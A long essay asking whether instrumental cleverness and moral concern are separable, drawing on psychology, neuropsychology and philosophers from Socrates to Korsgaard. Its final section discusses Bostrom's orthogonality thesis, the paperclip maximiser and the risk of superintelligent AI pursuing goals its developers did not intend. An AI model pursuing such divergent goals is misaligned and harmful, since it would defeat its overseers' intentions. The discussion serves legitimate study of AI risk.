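# Whether instrumental intelligence and moral or prosocial intelligence are separable

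## What it would mean for the two to be separable

Instrumental intelligence is skill at achieving ends, whatever they are. Moral or prosocial intelligence is a looser term for a mind's grasp of moral considerations, its concern for others and its readiness to act on that concern. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether these are two things or one. Some hold that intelligence can serve any goal, so a brilliant mind may also be vicious. Others hold that fully developed practical intelligence includes moral insight, so a brilliant villain's practical intelligence is incomplete. Psychologists, neurologists and students of animal behaviour have since added evidence, and researchers now ask the same question about AI systems.

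Much of the disagreement comes from how the words are used, and two invented people help clarify them. Ray sells worthless pension plans to retirees. He plans months ahead, keeps two sets of accounts, and can tell within a minute whether a customer is lonely, proud, or afraid of running out of money. Joan volunteers at a food bank. She would give a stranger her coat, but she double-books the van, and she once spent an hour trying to cheer up a widower without noticing that he wanted her to leave.

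Ray has instrumental capacity, which is skill at predicting, planning and choosing means, whatever the ends. This is close to what Aristotle called "cleverness". Ray also has social cognition, the ability to work out what others think, feel and intend, which can serve kindness or manipulation equally well. Joan has rather little of either. Moral understanding is the ability to recognise, explain and apply moral considerations. Ray may have more of this than Joan too, since a good fraudster has to know what an honest adviser would say and why. But he lacks moral motivation, which is being moved to act by moral considerations, while Joan has plenty of it.

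Prosocial behaviour here means action that benefits others, whatever its motive. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, found a definition in only 70 of 273 articles on the subject in four psychology journals. Some researchers define prosocial behaviour by its intention, some by its result, and some by whether society approves of it. Praying in private for a sick friend is prosocial if defined by intention, but probably not if defined by result. On a definition by results, the large gift Ray makes to a hospital to look respectable is prosocial, and Joan's botched delivery is not. Benefiting people takes skill, so prosocial behaviour in this sense can hardly be wholly independent of instrumental capacity, even if moral motivation is.

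### Four senses of "separable"

Calling two capacities separable can mean that they are different concepts, that a mind could have one without the other, that they are statistically unrelated, or that different mechanisms produce them. These claims are easy to confuse, but settling one does not settle the others.

Two concepts can be distinct even if the things they describe always occur together. "Triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" differ in meaning, yet every triangle that fits one description also fits the other. So being able to define cleverness without mentioning goodness does not show that either could exist alone.

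Philosophers dispute whether moral understanding and moral motivation could be separated. Moral internalism is the view that judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) presents the "amoralist" as the test case, an apparently rational person who seems to make moral judgements but is utterly indifferent to them. An internalist has to deny that such a person sincerely makes those judgements. The opposing view, often called Humean when its defenders take moral judgements to be beliefs, is that belief alone never moves anyone. A desire is also needed, and Ray may not have it. But internalism requires only some motivation, however weak, so it is consistent with a Ray who feels slightly reluctant and carries on selling.

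The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal (something wanted for its own sake). This is also a claim about possibility, so it could be true even if every intelligent creature that ever lived had been kind.

Whether two traits are correlated is also a separate question from whether they share a mechanism. Long arms tend to go with long legs because the same genes and childhood diet affect both, but arms and legs are still distinct limbs. A typist's speed and accuracy depend on the same hands, yet pushing for one often reduces the other. Even if two things have different mechanisms, one may not be able to exist without the other. The heart and the lungs are different organs, but a person needs both to live.

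### How often correlated traits come apart

People sometimes treat a positive correlation between intelligence and some moral measure as though it showed that clever people are good. A worked example shows how little a modest correlation rules out. Suppose that two traits are normally distributed in a population (the familiar bell curve, for both together) with correlation r. The share of people above the median on both is then

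1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

The result, Sheppard's formula, dates from the nineteenth century and is still used, for example in *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026), a work on algorithms. The second trait can be written as r times the first trait plus √(1 − r²) times an independent normal quantity. If each person is plotted with the first trait on one axis and the independent quantity on the other, the cloud of points is round, so the share of people inside any wedge drawn from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. The people above both medians fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus arcsin(r). When r is 0.3, arcsin(r) is about 17.5 degrees, so the wedge is about 107.5 degrees and contains just under 30% of people.

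Half the population is above the median on the first trait. If 30% of the population is above the median on both traits, then 20% is above the median on the first and below it on the second. That 20% makes up 40% of the people who are above the median on the first trait.

| Correlation r | Above the median on both | Of those above on one trait, share below on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
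| 0.3 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 14% |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for this field. In *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?*, Ding, Shao and colleagues (2018) gave 264 Chinese students a test of moral judgement and then asked how many minutes they would spend on another survey without pay. Test score and minutes offered correlated at 0.27 among the men and 0.29 among the women.

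Exceptions remain common even far from the average. With r at 0.3, about a quarter of people who are two standard deviations above average on one trait are below the median on the other. But a positive correlation makes it much rarer to be very high on one trait and very low on the other. If the traits were unrelated, roughly one person in 1,900 would be more than two standard deviations above average on the first and more than two below on the second. At 0.3, it would be closer to one in 19,000. So if intelligence and concern for others were mildly correlated, a population would contain many people who were somewhat clever and somewhat selfish, but few who, like Ray, were very clever and very selfish.

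### Double dissociation and shared machinery

To study mechanism, which this arithmetic doesn't address, researchers mostly look at how changing one thing affects another. Sternberg (1999) proposes treating two parts of a mental process as separate if each can be modified without the other. He looks for one factor that affects part A but not part B, and another that affects B but not A. The factor may be an experimental manipulation, and in much of neuropsychology it is a brain injury.

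If a patient stays clever after a brain injury but stops caring about other people, this is only weak evidence that the injury damaged a separate moral faculty, because the lost ability may simply be the harder one. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) points out that many people who walk normally can hardly run, even though running uses the same legs. Considerate behaviour might likewise require everything that planning does, plus some self-restraint.

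Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, a pair of cases in which one has ability A without B and the other has B without A. For example, a broken leg stops people from running but not from throwing, and a broken throwing arm does the reverse. The standard examples from neuropsychology concern memory. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes the patient HM, who after surgery on both temporal lobes could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fit the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that memories reach the long-term store through the short-term one, so long-term memory could fail while short-term memory still worked. But another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet learned new material normally. The psychologist Tim Shallice called the case theoretically impossible when he first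 heard of it. It moved opinion towards the view that there is a second route into long-term memory.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof. Suppose one underlying quantity drives performance on both tasks, and more of it never makes either performance worse. If patient A outperforms patient B on the first task, A must have more of the quantity. If B outperforms A on the second task, B must have more of it. Both cannot be true, so one such quantity cannot explain both results. As Davies explains, following Shallice, the comparison must be between patients. It is not enough that A does better at the first task than at the second while B does the reverse. Performance on one task might change little under light damage and fall sharply under heavy damage, while performance on the other declines steadily. A lightly injured patient and a badly injured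 one could then show opposite profiles from damage to a single system, even though the lightly injured patient was better at both tasks.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities use separate machinery. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines someone who knows nothing of anatomy and meets one person allergic to prawns and another allergic to peanuts. Each can eat what the other cannot, so the observer would, by the usual inference, conclude that prawns and peanuts have separate digestive systems. But both foods share nearly the whole system, and the difference lies in some small chemical step. Chater and Ganis made a similar point with an electronic memory circuit of seven parts, which could either repeat its input as it arrived or hold on to one item. Of the 30 faults they tabulated, 5 destroyed only the ability to repeat, 9 destroyed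 only the ability to hold, and 16 destroyed both. This is a clear double dissociation, even though no part of the circuit belonged to just one of the tasks.

Davies responds to such cases by treating double dissociation as evidence for separate components, not proof. It supports them by inference to the best explanation, as evidence supports theories elsewhere in science, and it can favor one of two theories without settling which is true. This seems right, and it suggests asking how much machinery two abilities share instead of whether they share any. For instance, Ray and a competent version of Joan would both need social cognition but would do different things with it.

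If planning and moral conduct relied on largely the same mechanisms, brain damage would usually impair both, starting with the more demanding one, and patients whose less demanding ability was more impaired would be rare. Training that improved one would tend to improve the other. But the loss of both abilities is, on its own, weak evidence that they share mechanisms, because two separate mechanisms may be so close together in the brain that most injuries to one also damage the other.

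Applying the method to morals rather than memory raises a further difficulty. HM could not form new memories however hard he tried, whereas Ray could stop cheating pensioners if he wanted to. A test that records only what Ray does will not show whether he lacks an ability or just doesn't want to use it.

### The measures and what they leave out

Four kinds of measure turn up again and again in this field, and each of them covers only part of what its name suggests.

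People who do well on one kind of intelligence-test problem, such as reasoning, vocabulary or memory, tend to do well on the others. General intelligence is the common factor behind this pattern, and it is a reasonable stand-in for part of instrumental capacity. Fair and Fasko (2025), in *Intelligence and Moral Development*, draw on the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who uses "intelligence" only for what the tests measure and argues that they don't measure much of rational thought. Good decisions also depend on learned rules and habits, which he calls mindware. For example, if a disease affects 2 people in 10,000 and a test for it wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, there will be about 500 false alarms for every 2 patients the test catches. Yet most people take a positive result to mean that the patient is very probably ill, and a bright person who has never learned to ask how common the disease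 is may well make the same mistake. The tests also don't measure what a person wants, which is all that separates Ray from an honest accountant.

For moral understanding, the classic instrument comes from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. His interviewers told people a story, most famously that of a man whose dying wife needs a drug he cannot afford, and asked whether he should steal it. Kohlberg scored the reasons and not the verdict. He sorted them into three levels of two stages each:

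- **Preconventional:** avoiding punishment, then getting a fair return for oneself.
- **Conventional:** being a good person in the eyes of others, then upholding law and order.
- **Postconventional:** treating laws as a social contract that people may revise, then following universal principles.

Kohlberg thought that moral judgement could itself motivate action, and that people's conduct would come to match their judgement as they matured. The evidence for this is thin. Ding and colleagues cite studies in which moral judgement explained only 10% of the variance in moral conduct, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. They also cite a study in which 97% of participants declared a concern for the environment, but only 2% then picked up litter lying near a bin. In their own study, the students offered minutes but did not have to deliver them, so the result is not quite a measure of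 conduct. A scoring system that rewards good reasons will also tend to reward people who are good at giving reasons, so Ray would probably score well.

In a sacrificial dilemma, people judge whether to harm one person to save several. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers have usually called the choice to sacrifice the one "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act does the most good for everyone counted impartially, and the refusal "deontological", after theories built on duties and rules. The label "utilitarian" is misleading. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, found that people who favoured the sacrifice tended to have more egocentric attitudes and more lenient views of plain wrongdoing,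 and showed no greater impartial concern for others. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports that favouring the sacrifice has either no relation or a negative one to measures of impartial concern, such as willingness to give money to people in poor countries. Answers also depend on things an impartial judge would ignore. According to *Sidetracked by trolleys*, ordinary people endorse the sacrifice more readily when they stand to gain from it, and their answers depend heavily on whether the victims are compatriots or foreigners. Someone may approve of killing one to save five because he cares about the five or because killing the one does not trouble him much, and his answer alone does not show which.

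It may not reveal what he would do, either. In the experiment behind *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, participants had to decide whether to give an electric shock to one live mouse or let five others receive it. (The shock was fake, but they did not know that.) Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict their choice, though they did partly predict how people felt and thought while making it. The comparison was imperfect because the researchers compared the real choice with answers to a battery of imaginary cases, and did not ask people for a moral verdict on the mice. Still, judging people's character by their trolley answers assumes that those answers predict behavior, and in this experiment they did not.

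Economic games come closer to measuring conduct, because players usually decide about real money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and chooses how much to give to a stranger. In the public goods game, several players choose how much to pay into a shared pot. Giving money benefits others, so these games measure prosocial behaviour defined by its results. Pfattheicher and colleagues argue that a measure should match the definition behind it, and by that standard a transfer alone does not measure altruism defined as a motive. A player may give out of concern for the stranger or to look decent in front of the experimenter. When the game has many rounds, players can also profit later from being generous now, so a patient fraudster would cooperate until the last round.

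## Cleverness and practical wisdom in the philosophy of practical reason

Practical reason is reasoning about what to do. Philosophers disagree about whether it covers only the choice of means to ends a person already has, or also the choice of ends. On the first view, Ray has as much of it as an honest adviser of equal talent. On the second, he may reason badly however well he plans.

### Virtue as knowledge

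Socrates, as Plato portrays him, holds that virtue is knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly. In Plato's *Protagoras*, a dialogue of the early fourth century BC, he admits that most people believe otherwise. They say that someone can know what is best and still not do it, because pleasure, fear or anger overcomes them. Socrates says they think of knowledge as a slave that any other force can drag about.

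Socrates argues against the common view that pleasure can overcome a man and make him do what he knows to be bad. He starts from a premise he expects people who hold this view to accept: pleasure is the only good thing and pain the only bad one, counting later pleasures and pains as well as present ones. Overindulgence in drink is bad because it ends in disease and poverty, and painful surgery is good because it ends in health. But if pleasure and good are the same thing, the man overcome by pleasure does what is bad because the good overcomes him, which sounds absurd. Socrates can make sense of this only if the man accepts a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good. Nobody who saw the two sizes correctly would do that, so he must have misjudged them. Tonight's drink looks bigger than next year's illness, just as nearby objects look bigger than distant ones. The man lacks skill in measurement,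 which is a kind of knowledge. Later in the dialogue, Socrates extends the point to courage, arguing that cowards avoid battle because they are mistaken about what is dreadful.

This assumes that desire always follows a person's estimate of what is better. But someone may know that the hangover will outweigh the party and still want the party more. It is also unclear whether Socrates believed the argument's premise that pleasure is the good. Josh Wilburn, a scholar of Plato, attributes that belief to the majority and to Protagoras, the professional teacher whom Socrates is questioning. If Wilburn is right, the argument shows what they would have to accept, and Socrates may have had other grounds for the conclusion.

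"Bad" in this argument also means bad for the person who does it. Ray could measure his own future pleasures and pains without error and go on selling worthless pensions, unless cheating people is bad for the cheat. Socrates gets his listeners to agree that honourable actions are also good and pleasant, but he gives a reader who doubts this little reason to accept it.

Treating virtue as a skill like others raises a further difficulty. A wrestler who falls on purpose is a better wrestler than one who cannot help falling. At the end of Plato's *Hippias Minor*, Socrates concludes by the same reasoning that whoever does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", will be the good man, though neither he nor Hippias can accept this. Stefou argues in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?* that the dialogue is consistent with Socrates' other views, since the just man refuses to act unjustly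 precisely because he does not wish to. That seems a natural reply, but it describes the just man by what he wants as well as by what he can do.

Plato thought that wicked people could be clever. In the *Republic*, he describes the clever rogue, a man with a small soul who sees very sharply how to achieve his ends and does more harm the cleverer he is.

### Aristotle's one-way separation

Aristotle answers the puzzle about the wrestler in the *Nicomachean Ethics* by arguing that practical wisdom is a virtue and not a craft. He writes that in a craft, the person who errs willingly is preferable to the one who errs by accident, but with practical wisdom the reverse is true. A teacher who misspells a word on purpose, to check whether the class is paying attention, spells better than a pupil who misspells it by mistake. But a man who betrays a friend on purpose is not wiser than one who does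 so through a misunderstanding.

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve whatever goal we set ourselves. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but it is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom is a true and reasoned capacity to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. It requires cleverness, since a person who knew what was worth doing but could never bring it about would not be wise in action. It also requires the right goal.

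Aristotle next argues that only a good person has the right target. He says that reasoning about action needs a starting point of the form "since the end, the best thing, is such and such". Only a good person can see what belongs there, because wickedness perverts us and makes us mistaken about the starting points of action. Pleasure and pain corrupt only some kinds of judgement. A man ruined by pleasure can still see that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but he can no longer see what he ought to be acting for. So nobody can be practically wise without being good. Aristotle allows that a clever bad man may calculate correctly and get what he set out to get, but what he gets is a great evil for himself, so he has not deliberated well in the full sense.

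The separation therefore runs one way. A person can be clever without being practically wise, but not practically wise without being clever.

This tells us something about real minds only if the claim that vice blinds people is more than a definition. If "practical wisdom" simply means cleverness plus good ends, no villain could ever be a counterexample. If the claim is about what bad habits do to judgement, it could be false, and Ray, who has good moral understanding, looks like evidence against it. Aristotle could reply that Ray resembles the young, who can become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom takes experience. On subjects that depend on experience, he says, they use the proper language without conviction. Ray may likewise have moral understanding without the kind of grasp that makes an end his own. But this reply makes some motivation part of that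 grasp, so it no longer shows that Ray has failed to notice any fact.

Aristotle draws a similar distinction between two forms of virtue. Natural virtue is an inborn tendency to be just, brave or self-controlled. Children and animals have it, he says, but without reason it is plainly harmful, and he compares its owner to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. Joan, who is generous and disorganised, is an example. Someone with natural virtue who acquires practical wisdom has virtue in the strict sense. A person can have one natural virtue without another, such as bravery without fairness. But anyone who has one strict virtue has them all, because each requires practical wisdom and practical wisdom brings the rest. On this account, Socrates was right that the virtues cannot exist without knowledge, but wrong that they are forms of it.

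For Aristotle, therefore, separability depends on a person's stage of development. Cleverness and natural kindness can each exist without the other, but practical wisdom and strict virtue cannot. If he is right, we would expect to find every mixture of cleverness and natural kindness, but nobody who is reliably good at helping others without a fair amount of instrumental capacity.

Scholars disagree about how much of this is the work of reason. In the same chapter, Aristotle says that virtue makes the aim right and practical wisdom makes right the things that lead to it. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* rejects the reading that character supplies the ends and reason only looks for means, though the sentence taken alone suggests it. It points out that one can say the amygdala regulates fear and the hypothalamus hunger without implying that either works alone. The reading also leaves Aristotle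 without an answer to the chapter's opening question of what use practical wisdom is. If it only found means, a person who lacked it could ask someone else, as patients ask a doctor without studying medicine. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* proposes that practical wisdom also governs how a person carries out a decision, so that the act expresses his own knowledge of why it is a fine thing to do, which an adviser cannot supply.

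The dispute affects what Aristotle would say is wrong with Ray. If character alone sets ends, the fault is in Ray's character, not his reason. But Aristotle says that wickedness deceives us about ends, and a person can only be deceived about something he could have got right. This is evidence against the view that reason plays no part in setting ends.

### Hume's argument that reason has no ends

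David Hume drew a much sharper contrast between reason and ends in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), arguing that reason does not set ends and cannot by itself move anyone to act.

Hume's argument begins with the claim that reason's role is to discover truth and falsehood. A belief is true if it agrees with the facts or, like "seven is more than five", with the relations between ideas. But a desire does not represent anything, so it cannot agree or disagree with either. Being thirsty, for example, is not a claim that something is the case. In a passage from the *Treatise* quoted in Finlay's *Against All Reason?*, Hume concludes that passions, volitions and actions can be neither contrary to reason nor in conformity with it.

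For Hume, knowledge of cause and effect does not supply a motive either. Ray can work out that a certain letter will frighten a customer into signing, but if he did not care whether she signed, knowing this would give him no more reason to send it. Hume makes this point in a sentence that *Empirical and Rational Normativity* treats as fundamental to the Humean view: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." He thus roughly accepts the picture of the slave that Socrates thought was a popular mistake.

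Hume allows that we can call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. A man may want to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds gin when it holds petrol, or he may choose a means that will not work. In both cases, strictly speaking, the mistake is in the belief. If the beliefs are true, Hume holds, no preference is contrary to reason, even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratch on one's finger. Someone with that preference is still open to moral disapproval, which Hume thought comes from feeling, chiefly from our sympathy with those who suffer. A spectator can feel it very strongly without finding any error in the person's reasoning.

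Even the idea that reason requires people to take the means to their ends is hard to find in Hume. Elizabeth Radcliffe reads him as holding that practical reasoning exists and is wholly instrumental. Others, including Finlay, think his argument implies that no action can be irrational, since actions are neither true nor false, whether or not they serve one's ends.

Hume's argument depends on its first step, the claim that reason only discovers truths. If that is right, reason cannot require an action, but Kantians deny the claim. *Skepticism about practical reason* (Korsgaard, 1986) argues that Hume's further claim about motives gives the argument no independent support. If there were principles of reason about what to do, rational people would be people whom those principles could motivate. So Hume cannot show that there are no such principles by pointing out that reason fails to motivate.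 He would first have to show that reason provides no principles for action.

### Kant's two kinds of requirement

Immanuel Kant distinguished two kinds of imperative in practical reason. The first is the hypothetical imperative, which states what to do if one wills a certain end. Kant says in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) that in questions of skill, nobody asks whether the end is rational and good. The instructions a doctor needs to cure a man and those a poisoner needs to kill him are of equal value, since each serves its purpose perfectly.

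Such an instruction binds people because willing an end, unlike merely wishing for it, means setting oneself to bring it about, which already includes using the means. So anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, as far as reason governs his actions. A poisoner who finds the means distasteful is no longer bound by the instruction if he gives up the murder.

The second kind is the categorical imperative, which holds whatever a person wants. In Kant's best-known wording, it requires people to act only on a maxim, or personal rule of action, that they could will as a universal law. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't mean to keep. If everyone in difficulty did the same, nobody would believe such promises and the plan would not work. Ray's frauds likewise depend on most people who sell pensions being honest. The objection to Ray,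 even if his calculations are correct, is that he makes an exception of himself to a rule he needs others to follow.

Kant therefore agrees with Hume that a person can be skilled at finding means whether or not their ends are good, but he thinks reason can do more than find means. He also says that useful qualities such as self-control have no unconditional worth and presuppose a good will. Coolness, for example, makes a villain more dangerous and more abominable.

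### Can the requirement to take means stand alone?

Many philosophers accept Kant's first kind of requirement but doubt the second, holding that rationality requires people only to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard (2008) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997) that this position is incoherent, because nobody can be required to take the means to an end unless some ends are also required.

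Korsgaard's argument in *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) starts from the idea that a person can understand a real requirement and still violate it. If "you ought to see a dentist" meant only that you would go if you understood what going would do for you, it would be a prediction, like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. People can usually be relied on to take the means to their ends, but that doesn't show that reason requires them to. If they could also be relied on to cry and stamp their feet when criticised, it would not follow that reason required them to do that.

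So it must be possible to have an end, know the means and fail to take them. Korsgaard's example is a woman who resolves to conquer her fear of roller coasters, but walks away in terror when her turn comes. If her end is whatever she wants most at each moment, she has not failed at anything, because her end changed when she became frightened. She failed only if the end she had set herself still had some authority over her at that point. Korsgaard thinks it could have that authority only if she thought it was good, or thought that her willing it made it good. If nothing could count for or against an end, she could drop it whenever the means became unpleasant, and the requirement to take the means would never bind her.

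The same reasoning causes trouble for egoists. Economists often assume that means-end rationality alone requires people to satisfy as many of their desires as possible, weighted by strength. But a requirement to take the means to one's ends does not determine which ends to have. If an angry man wants to break a window, it does not require him to put his long-run satisfaction first. As Korsgaard argues, the egoist has brought in a theory of what is good for people. Even for readers who reject the rest of her argument, this shows that prudence needs a defence too, since concern for one's own old age is no more a product of instrumental reasoning alone than concern for strangers is.

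Even if this argument works and people must regard their ends as good, it does not show that they must be moral. Ray can regard his ends as good, since he thinks comfort is good and wants his children to go to good schools. To get from here to morality, Korsgaard argues that to will an end is to give oneself a law, and that a law must be universal. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that reasons are general but thinks this is a modest point. If being in the mood for an action film gives me a reason to see one tonight, it gives me a similar reason on similar nights, but this hardly commits me to making laws for everyone.

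Wallace also denies that people must think well of what they choose. A lecturer may skip his class for the beach while believing that the pleasure gives him no reason to go. Many people are very good at putting off work they consider worthwhile. Wallace calls this cleverness, adapting Aristotle's word to mean effectiveness in pursuing ends one believes to be bad. These cases seem to me the most damaging to Korsgaard's view because they are so common, as when someone cleans the kitchen to avoid doing a tax return.

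Finlay objects from the opposite direction. He thinks there is no requirement to take the means to one's ends, and he looks for a version that people can violate but nobody could reasonably reject. "If you want something, do what it takes" can reasonably be rejected, because a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring, and could get one only by stealing it, should drop the plan. Adding "or stop wanting it" does not help, because someone who longs for world peace, and believes that only the slaughter of half of humanity would bring it about, need not stop valuing peace. The version that survives is about intention, and requires anyone who intends an end, and believes that some act is necessary for it, to intend the act or give up the end.

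Nobody could reasonably reject that, but Finlay argues that nobody can violate it either. To intend an end is to intend to act to bring it about, so a person will plan to do whatever he believes the end requires. Suppose a smoker resolves never to smoke again, starting now, and an hour later knowingly lights a cigarette. Finlay cannot imagine that he still has the intention as he lights it. He has abandoned it or replaced it with a plan to stop tomorrow, though he may still wish he were a non-smoker. The woman at the roller coaster has likewise stopped intending to ride. When people call such behaviour irrational, Finlay suggests, they mean that the person has acted on a passing impulse against a stable desire, as when a footballer commits a foul in a rage and loses his team the match.

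Forgetting is a harder case for Finlay. A woman may intend all week to post a letter on Friday, walk past the postbox that day while distracted, and remember on Saturday. She seems to have had the intention throughout. Finlay replies that this may be a failure of memory, or that she may not really have intended to post the letter at that moment, and that the standard examples of irrationality are different anyway. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a subtle question about when an intention lapses.

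Finlay and Korsgaard agree more than they appear to, since both accept that a requirement about means would need further requirements about ends. Korsgaard accepts the requirement about means and infers that there are also requirements about ends, while Finlay denies that there are requirements about ends and so gives up the one about means. Other Humeans accept neither position. *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* defends the view that reasons can rest on an agent's desires and values and still be binding on him.

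Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, raises a different objection from within Kant's philosophy, arguing that Kant was right to keep instrumental and moral reason apart. On this view, willing an end requires willing the means, whether the end is good or bad. The standards for choosing means come partly from knowledge of the laws of nature, which any plan has to respect, and partly from what works in practice. None of this requires moral self-government. Kong discusses G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has decided to kill someone. As Kong reads Korsgaard, the man's willing already commits him to a moral law that would make him abandon the murder. Kong thinks this weakens morality, because moral reason must be independent of instrumental reason to criticise it.

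This fits Ray better. An accomplice might tell him that an auditor will notice his second set of accounts, and a friend might tell him to stop robbing pensioners. Fixing the accounts, even perfectly, would not begin to address the friend's objection.

### The perfectly efficient villain

Suppose Ray improves until he makes no factual mistakes, never chooses a poor means, and never gives in to an impulse he has decided to resist. He also knows exactly what his frauds do to his customers.

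Socrates would say that such a man is impossible, because Ray would stop if he knew that what he does is bad. If he does not know, he is ignorant of the most important thing. Aristotle would accept that Ray exists and is clever, but deny that he is practically wise, because his reason is defective and he cannot see what is worth aiming at. Hume would find no defect in Ray's reason and call him merely bad. Finlay's view leads to the same verdict. It also implies that intending the means he believes necessary is no achievement of Ray's, since nobody can do otherwise. Ray differs from a bungling crook in his knowledge and skill.

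On Kong's reading, Kant would find Ray at fault in only one of the two uses of reason. Korsgaard would argue instead that by pursuing his ends, Ray claims that they are good, and that if he cannot justify that claim, his reasons for taking the means also fail. On her view, a villain who saw nothing good in any end, including his own comfort, would have no reason to be efficient.

Finding a man like Ray would be enough to refute Socrates's position, but not the others. Some philosophers have looked for such a man among psychopaths, and they disagree about whether psychopaths are evidence against the view that morality is a requirement of reason. Researchers could partly test Aristotle's claim about blindness by checking whether cruel people fail to notice things that kind people notice. The rest of the disagreement is about whether Ray falls short of a standard of reason, and measuring how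 well he plans could not settle that. Aristotle, Hume and Kant all accept that skill at reaching ends can serve bad ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom means this skill, with no standard for ends, when he defends the orthogonality thesis.

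## Whether high intelligence could serve any goal: the arguments

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that either can change without the other. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is instrumental capacity. He thinks it is easy to conceive of an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The second of these, the paperclip maximiser, has become the standard example.

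Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis with the qualification "more or less", which he applies both to the level of intelligence and to the goal, so it allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long.

Whether high intelligence could serve any goal depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he suffers like anyone else. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom does not need to settle that question, because he counts skill at planning as intelligence, and the man could still be excellent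 at planning.

Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Hume's view that belief alone never motivates anyone would help the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. If some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a very intelligent agent might still never acquire them, or might have a stronger desire that outweighs them. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully comprehends them is moved to act on them, an agent might be a superb planner and lack the faculty needed to fully comprehend them. This possibility makes the thesis hard to refute, but it leaves open whether a planner that good could lack that faculty.

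### Possible, likely or unrelated

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims: that highly intelligent minds with bad or bizarre goals are possible, that such minds are likely, and that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. The first claim doesn't imply the other two. Similarly, a house of any size could be painted purple, but purple mansions could still be rare, and a house's size could still help predict its colour.

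Bostrom's thesis is the claim about possibility. He says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal would be easy. Elsewhere in the article he does make a claim about likelihood, that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. Whether that is true depends on how the AI is built. It is plausible for a machine whose programmers write its goal as a formula, but less so for one that learns from billions of pages of human writing, because the people in that writing rarely have such goals.

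Another argument holds that a dangerous superintelligence is likely, not merely possible. Few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence with a randomly chosen goal would probably be dangerous. But developers choose goals deliberately, so the danger depends on how far the system's actual goal differs from the one they intended. How often the two differ depends on training methods, and cannot be worked out from which goals are possible.

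Even if every combination of intelligence and goals were possible, the two could still be related in practice. For example, developers might take more care over the goals of their most capable systems. Learning that a system was highly intelligent would then give us some evidence about its goals.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, then defends a narrower version. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, for example, will not stay efficient for long, and it is hard to see how it became efficient. Other goals are too complicated to use, such as one that the agent would need twenty years to work out each time it checked. Armstrong sets both kinds aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. He concentrates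 on high intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent.

Armstrong begins with purely theoretical agents such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that receives a numerical reward and chooses whatever actions it expects to earn the most. The mathematics does not depend on what the reward is for, so an AIXI rewarded for paperclips would be an ideal maker of paperclips. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines giving an agent of this kind the job of designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is physically possible.

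Armstrong argues that anyone who denies that high intelligence could serve some particular goal must also believe that a human society with huge resources and a million years to spend could neither build an efficient machine with that goal nor achieve the goal by its own efforts. The second claim is especially hard to believe. But Armstrong suggests that the society's motive might be a threat from some powerful being, and people who made paperclips under threat would want to survive, not to have paperclips. His example therefore shows that great skill can serve nearly any goal, but not quite that a highly skilled mind could want nearly anything for its own sake.

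Armstrong next argues that if humans can build AI about as capable as a person, they can build it with almost any goal that people can understand. If the machine's goal is a separate part of its program, they could swap it for another. Neural networks may have no such part, so he points to the range of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial killers. A digital copy of a person's brain would share that person's goals, however strange.

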